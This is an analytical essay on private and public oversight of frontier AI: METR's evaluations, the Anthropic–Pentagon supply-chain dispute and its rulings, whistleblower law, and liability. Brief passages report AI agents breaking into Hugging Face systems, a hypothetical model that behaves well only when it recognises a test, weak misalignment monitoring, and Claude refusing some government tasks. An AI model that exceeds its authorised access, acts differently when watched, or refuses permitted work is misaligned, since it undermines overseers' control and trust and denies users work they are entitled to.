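METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is probably the best-known private evaluator. It has looked further inside AI companies than most outsiders, and its work in 2026 is a fair baseline for what private oversight can achieve without government help.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version private, much as SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic had good grounds for calling the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion.

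Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

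Examples in the internal report, which the public could not see, led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders read the private files, but the public still has to take METR's word for what they contain.

The October review was fairly light. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is a small way in which government pressure has supported private inspection.

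METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators had deeper access for this report, but it was less open. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

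That reason is plausible, since rivals would read such a report closely, but it also suits the company. However, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. An evaluator of a classified project might have to conceal that the project existed.

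METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

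Critics still doubt that METR is much of a check. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and that METR's people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably forbid some of these relationships.

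The complaint about access is the most serious, because METR would still depend on Anthropic's permission even with more and better staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR some access for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR recorded almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. However, all four took part voluntarily and could decline next time.

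### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from its staff, so it matters whether staff feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what the researchers had shared or with whom.

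The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

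Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety and meant well. A company can also easily describe unwelcome candour as a breach of policy. However, OpenAI had let METR investigate an embarrassing incident, and METR had published a detailed report on it in late August.

The dismissals' effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. The researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a good reason to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI's private ownership and its invitation to METR did not guarantee that its staff could speak freely to the evaluator.

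California's SB 53 may not help an engineer in that position, because its whistleblower protection does not mention reports to private evaluators. If lawmakers want external audits to work, they could extend the protection to staff who answer an auditor's questions.

### Who can inspect classified AI work

METR could not inspect a classified model even if the developer wanted it to. People need a security clearance and an official reason to see the material, and an organization normally needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. The government therefore controls who may audit its secret projects, though four kinds of inspector can get access.

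| Inspector | Usual access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Staff and records of their own agency, including classified ones | The agency's leaders can block some investigations, and the president can dismiss the inspector |
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings, documents and budgets | They rely heavily on what officials tell them |
| Government Accountability Office | Records of most federal bodies | It cannot sue for certain intelligence records |
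| Cleared evaluators, such as national laboratories | Whatever the sponsoring agency allows | They need permission to publish, and the agency can end the work |

The NSA has an inspector general, who could examine whether the director consistently applies the secret threshold for covered frontier models. Executive Order 14409 does not require such a review. Inspectors general also tend to look at management more than at technology. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on Project Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse drone images. The report examined how officials had managed the contracts and did not test the models.

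Congress has stronger powers, because it can issue subpoenas and cut off a project's money. The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But for the most secret Pentagon programmes, the defence secretary can waive the normal reports and brief only a few committee leaders, who may have no technical staff in the room. A senator in that position would find it hard to judge a claim that a model was safe.

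The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, can normally sue a federal agency that refuses to hand over records, but not when the records concern an activity the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president who placed a frontier AI project inside an intelligence agency could therefore keep the office from auditing much of it, while the same project would be easier to audit at an ordinary science laboratory.

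How much these inspectors can examine depends on the developer's tie to the state. If a private developer has a classified contract, they can trace the government's money and review the work done under that contract, but they have no general right to examine the rest of the company. If the federal government owned the developer outright, they could have access to most of its records, including those on its commercial models. That would be more access than any private developer has to allow official inspectors today. However, the inspectors would report mainly to other officials and might be unable to tell the public what they found.

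### Whistleblowers inside and outside government

Suppose an engineer discovers that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and managers refuse to delay its release. The engineer's legal position depends heavily on who the employer is and whether the work is secret.

An engineer at a private developer doing unclassified work may be protected by SB 53, if it covers the job and the danger, or by other employment law. Talking to a journalist could break a confidentiality agreement and get the engineer fired, but it would not normally be a crime unless the engineer disclosed something like a trade secret.

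An engineer at a defence contractor can report gross mismanagement, a breach of law connected to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The engineer can take the report to members of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or a responsible manager, among others. If the contractor retaliates, the inspector general investigates, and the head of the agency can order the company to reinstate the engineer with back pay. The engineer can also sue in federal court. But the law does not protect an engineer who gives classified details to someone without clearance, and the engineer could go to prison for it.

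Staff at CAISI have the ordinary protections of federal employees. They can generally disclose a serious danger even to the press, as long as the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. The board that hears their retaliation complaints is less independent than it used to be, since the president can probably now dismiss its members at will.

Congress left intelligence employees out of the main whistleblower statute. Under a separate 1998 law, an NSA analyst can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An analyst who wants to approach the committees directly must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely.

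The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". That exclusion could be a serious obstacle to raising concerns about AI. An analyst who thought the secret threshold for dangerous models was too lenient might be told that this was a policy disagreement, because there is no settled scientific standard for where the threshold should be.

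Later rules forbid retaliation against intelligence employees and, since 2018, intelligence contractors. But these workers generally cannot sue. Instead, they complain to an inspector general and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The agency head usually then decides what to do.

Officials can also delay a complaint that an inspector general has found credible and urgent. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general made that finding about a complaint over President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not send it to Congress by the seven-day deadline. The committees received it more than three weeks late, after the inspector general had told them it existed and the press had reported the dispute.

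## Defence contracts and who decides on use and release

An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe for some task can complain or resign, and the developer can refuse to sell the model for that task. Anthropic refused such a sale to the Pentagon in February 2026, and the government's response led to two conflicting court rulings on how far a customer may go in penalizing a refusal. A few months later, officials held back models that developers wanted to release.

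### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and relies mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

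Military customers used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person deciding to fire. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

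In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes these ruled out, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mainly about who should decide how Claude could be used.

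Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

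### The Defense Production Act

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The Act lets the government put its orders first, but under Commerce Department regulations, a company may reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item.

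Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that it wanted software Anthropic already supplied, and that removing a contract term does not make it a new product. That reply is fairly good if the limits exist only in the contract. It is much weaker if officials want a developer to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks, because a power to have government orders filled first does not obviously include a power to change the product.

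The Defense Production Act can also add to a developer's safety duties. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress wrote both to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but their definitions differ in ways that mattered.

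| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Systems covered | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
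| Result | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law supported everything Hegseth had announced. The government conceded in court that he had no statutory authority to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government also conceded limits to section 3252. Under that section, defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

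#### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from changing suppliers. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government. She pointed to Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to an official memo that listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons it had become a risk. She also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted, and that the Pentagon had not properly considered milder measures, which the statute requires it to do.

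The evidence of danger was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the same time. Department rules made the under secretary for intelligence, not Michael, responsible for assessing the risk. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government later focused instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many technology suppliers could do the same.

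The government's behavior also undermined its case. Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

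Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation separately. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. A company that limits what its product will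 do for the government can fit both definitions. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority had treated an openly stated contract term as a security threat. Her reading fits the rest of the definition better, since the words around "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority's best textual point is that the law covers "any person", whereas section 3252 covers only adversaries.

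On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term. Henderson did not reach this issue, because she thought the statute did not allow the designation.

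The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit faulted Anthropic because Claude had refused some tasks for government users. Lin examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over using Claude in an overseas operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, that the company had taken no steps to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

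Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the refusal prompted the government's response, but it does not explain why that response went so far beyond ending a contract. However, the D.C. case concerned only the narrower exclusion, while Lin also had to rule on the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which look much more like punishment.

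#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had held that prompt notice afterwards was enough. The statute allows officials to delay notice for an urgent security reason.

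The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the section 4713 exclusion stands. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

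### Who should set the limits

Unlike Anthropic, the president and Congress are elected and are responsible for how the armed forces fight. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that, after the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A company that can veto a lawful operation has some control over national defence without having to answer for the result.

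The argument is also practical. Soldiers need to know in advance whether a tool will work, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's permission to use it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who supported the government in the D.C. case criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

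The Pentagon might accept Anthropic's two limits and still worry about further ones. Courthouse News reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" but pointed to its rules on election denial and misinformation. If every supplier sets rules based on its own moral views, the military could end up with different rules for each piece of software.

Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of the model, which it trained and has seen fail in ways that a customer may not have seen. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. An aircraft maker similarly states a maximum safe speed without trying to direct air force operations.

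The company also argued that it was free to decline a sale. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many others. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

These arguments are easier to reconcile than the politicians' language suggests. The government can decide how it fights while Anthropic decides what it sells, as long as either can end the contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. But ending a contract can be hard. Claude was already inside products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon, so dropping one contract would not have removed it. That is the best reason for an exclusion that also covers subcontractors, but it does not justify a ban at agencies with no military role.

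Other developers may care more about the size of the penalty than about the legal reasoning. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company with less money or weaker convictions would probably have signed.

### Limits based on values and on reliability

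Anthropic set its limit on autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might cause. Its limit on surveillance was mainly about values, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that, in the company's view, existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic also had a reliability concern about surveillance, fearing that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It said that dropping either limit would betray its founders' purpose in starting the company.

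The democratic argument is much stronger against a limit based on values than against one based on reliability. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to decide political questions, such as whether the state should be able to analyse everyone's movements. Whether a model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck is a technical question that testing can answer, and the answer may change with the next model. A developer that refuses on reliability grounds should therefore be able to show its evidence and say what result would change its mind.

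Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough to control weapons. Lin treated Anthropic's "practical and moral reasons" alike, as protected speech on a matter of public concern. The D.C. majority treated the reasons as irrelevant and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted by CCIA. The majority did worry about whether Claude would reliably do what the military asked. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

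The D.C. ruling also creates a problem for safety frameworks, which may commit a developer to withhold a model from tasks it cannot do safely. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could treat that commitment as a supply-chain risk even if the developer's tests were sound, as long as officials found in writing that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

The ruling might also discourage developers from building limits into their models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and the majority cited this training as evidence of risk. Yet at the hearing, Katsas asked why the company could not build its limit on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer said this was not currently possible. A model that receives only a request to identify vehicles in a photograph cannot reliably determine whether a missile strike will follow.

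### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and published some of the terms. They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that the parties had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use the service.

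OpenAI relied more on technical control than Anthropic had. It said its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety filters, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. It also said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the limits.

The other leading suppliers have published much less. News reports in February 2026 said xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems. Reports in April said Google had agreed to let its models be used for any lawful government purpose. The reported text says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government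 asks.

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI, as published | Google, as reported | xAI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Most military and intelligence work | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Intentional domestic surveillance banned | Discouraged | No known limit beyond the law |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned where law or policy requires human control | Discouraged without human oversight | No known limit beyond the law |
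| Who controls safeguards | Anthropic trains the model; the Pentagon tests and runs it | OpenAI | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | Not public |
| Where the model runs | On government and contractors' systems | Cloud only | Classified networks | Classified networks |
| Who can change the arrangement | The Pentagon approves each new model | Both parties, by amending the contract | The government can request changes to filters | Not public |

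In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He wrote it within hours of losing the government's business and had reason to be bitter. On surveillance, OpenAI's amended wording looks about as strict as Anthropic's on paper. On weapons it is clearly weaker, because the Pentagon writes the policy on when a person must be in control. A promise to apply the policy as it stood in early 2026 helps only if that policy was strict enough.

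OpenAI may, in one respect, have more practical power over the military than Anthropic sought. OpenAI runs its model in the cloud and controls the filters, so it can notice a prohibited use and block it. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. The D.C. Circuit's definition of a supply-chain risk, read literally, could cover OpenAI's filters too. The main difference is that the Pentagon agreed to those filters, though it could change its mind.

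Outsiders cannot check most of this. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and the accounts of Google's and xAI's terms come from people who spoke to reporters. A legislature would have to ask for the contracts to find out what limits apply to military AI.

### What "lawful use" leaves open

A promise to use a model only lawfully limits its use only as far as the law does. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before the department builds or fields them. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The department can rewrite its own directive, and its deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

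The law on surveillance has a large gap as well. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get someone's long-term location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records, and the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought some without warrants. Until recently, nobody could employ enough analysts to follow millions of people, but a capable model removes that practical limit without any change in the law.

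Court rulings on what the law allows can also be secret. From 2006 a special intelligence court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, based on an unusually broad reading of a 2001 statute. The public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Until then, a supplier that asked whether the work was lawful would have been told, in good faith, that it was. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the programme.

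In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. The developer may not know what the use is, and even if it does, it may be unable to describe it to a court without disclosing secrets. State safety law offers little help, since a federal contract can override California's SB 53. A ban on specific uses, such as Anthropic's, gives both sides a clear term to cite in a dispute. Under a "lawful use" term, the supplier would have to argue that the use is illegal, and it will rarely have the chance to do so.

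### When the government was more cautious

In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Fable 5. Officials worried about the model's safeguards, while Anthropic wanted to keep it available. The two sides had held the opposite positions four months earlier, when the government punished Anthropic for restricting its own customer.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly authorises the Commerce Department to require a licence before anyone sends sensitive software or technology abroad, or shares some kinds of it with foreign citizens inside the United States. The Act also exempts most of the department's export control decisions from the court review that other agencies ordinarily face, so a developer has few quick ways to challenge one.

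The Act is a much less clear fit for a model that people use over the internet. Customers never receive the software, and for years the department's guidance generally did not treat remote use of a program as an export. The Act also gives officials no general power to stop a company from serving Americans in the United States. But a developer that cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones might still have to cut off everyone, in which case the trade rule would have the same effect as a recall.

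The legal basis for delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at around the same time is even weaker. No federal statute gave officials a general power to delay a release, and Executive Order 14409, signed that June, rules out mandatory licensing. The delay therefore probably depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate, since it was discussing a government shareholding with the same administration and could see what had happened to Anthropic.

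In both cases the state was more careful than the developer, which critics of government involvement rarely expect. Officials may have been right to be careful. If Fable 5's safeguards were easy to defeat, a few days of restricted access was a minor burden, and no private body had the power to impose it. But the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge, and a developer that disagreed had no obvious way to appeal.

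In February the government resisted limits on its own use of Claude, and in June it imposed limits on other people's use of Fable 5. This looks inconsistent if officials were acting out of caution about AI, but more consistent if they mainly wanted to make the decisions themselves. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have done both by instructing management. The June restriction would have been easier and perhaps faster. The February refusal would have been an argument between officials, and the public might never have heard of it.

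## Who is liable when a state-tied system causes harm

A hospital or family harmed by a military AI system normally can't enforce a contract like the one whose terms Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over, because they never signed it. They can sue for damages, but in the United States their chances depend heavily on whether the defendant is an ordinary company, a government supplier or the government itself.

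### How damages create a safety duty

Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a developer has a financial reason to take a precaution only if it expects the precaution to save more in damages than it costs. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

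Suppose a control that keeps an AI agent inside its authorised network costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The control prevents $4 million of expected losses, so a developer that expects to pay for its accidents will buy it. If a legal defence gives the developer a 75% chance of paying nothing, the control saves it only $1 million on average. The developer then has a financial reason to skip the control, although an accident would hurt everyone else just as much.

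An ordinary company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover, so the prospect of damages deters it least from causing the largest catastrophes. A minority government shareholding changes little, because the developer is still a private defendant and the government, like any other shareholder, is normally not liable for the company's debts.

### Suing the government

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. Until 1946, someone hurt by a careless federal employee usually had to persuade Congress to pass a special bill to compensate them. The Federal Tort Claims Act then let people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. The government paid about $525 million under the Act in the 2022 fiscal year (Contino and Kuersten, 2023, *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*).

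A standing federal fund generally pays court judgments, rather than the budget of the agency at fault. An agency that skipped the $2 million control would save its own money while the Treasury carried the financial risk of an accident, so damages probably deter agencies less than companies. Officials may still fear the embarrassment of a trial.

The Act also has a large exception for "discretionary functions". The Congressional Research Service's *The Feres Doctrine* describes it as covering injuries that result from employees' policy judgments or choices. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether it was the kind that involves public policy. The exception applies even if the employee abused their discretion. A decision about how much testing a military model needs would often qualify.

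A binding rule can remove officials' discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine sue over their claim that officials had licensed it without test data that the regulations required. If a federal regulation required specific tests before any agency deployed an AI agent, officials who skipped them could similarly lose the protection of the exception, though voluntary guidance wouldn't have that effect.

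The Act covers negligent or wrongful acts by government employees, and software is not an employee, so a victim harmed by an AI agent would have to find a person who configured or supervised it badly. The Supreme Court held in 1972, in a case about sonic booms from military aircraft, that the Act doesn't allow strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. No court appears to have decided what happens if an agent causes harm and nobody made an identifiable mistake.

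Members of the armed forces have even fewer options. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), they cannot sue the government for injuries "incident to military service", although they may receive military benefits. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider the rule in *Beck v. United States* (2025), even though Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that *Feres* was "a difficult decision to justify". Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a dissent that an airman's widow would therefore "recover nothing in tort for her husband's wrongful death". Soldiers will often be closest to a military AI system when it fails, so *Feres* prevents many of the most likely victims from suing the government.

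### Suing a contractor

Soldiers and their families often sue the manufacturer instead. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

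The Supreme Court created a defence for military suppliers by a 5–4 vote, and sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had weighed the evidence. A supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

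The conditions on specifications and conformity ensure that an official, and not just the supplier, considered the feature. Officials may have to trade safety against effectiveness in combat, and the Court didn't want state juries to second-guess those choices in suits against the supplier, which would pass the cost back to the government in higher prices. The warning condition removes a reason to hide dangers, since a supplier might otherwise lose the contract by disclosing one and would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

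The defence doesn't cover everything the government buys. If officials order standard helicopters by model number, they have shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. If they specify only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, the manufacturer can usually obey both the contract and a state's safety rules. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, still feared that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice a defect.

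Brennan's objection is especially strong for AI, because developers usually understand their models better than the officials who buy them. But developers may also find the defence harder to use. Koesters and Lemons point out in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that specifications for AI tend to describe what a system should do rather than how to build it, and that a system meets them only with some probability.

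#### Following the government's instructions

An older defence covers contractors that provide services. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes for the government on the Missouri River, and the diverted water washed away 95 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had followed its instructions.

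Contractors have often called this *Yearsley* immunity, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced on FindLaw) that it is only a defence. The case concerned a private immigration detention centre that made detainees clean without pay. Immunity would spare a contractor the trial and normally let it appeal at once if a judge rejected its claim, but a contractor that relies on *Yearsley* usually has to wait until the case is over to appeal. For an AI developer, that could mean handing over internal test results and having its engineers testify before any appeal.

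In April 2026, the Supreme Court again narrowed contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative employed under a Fluor contract had built a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Although Fluor was working under military command in a war zone, the Court ruled 6–3 that an injured soldier's lawsuit against it could continue, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

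The dissenters worried that such trials would let juries judge military decisions. Officers had cleared the bomber for work although they knew of his past links to the Taliban, and Fluor planned to blame them. The same could happen with AI, since a developer accused of weak safeguards would probably argue that commanders had used its model recklessly.

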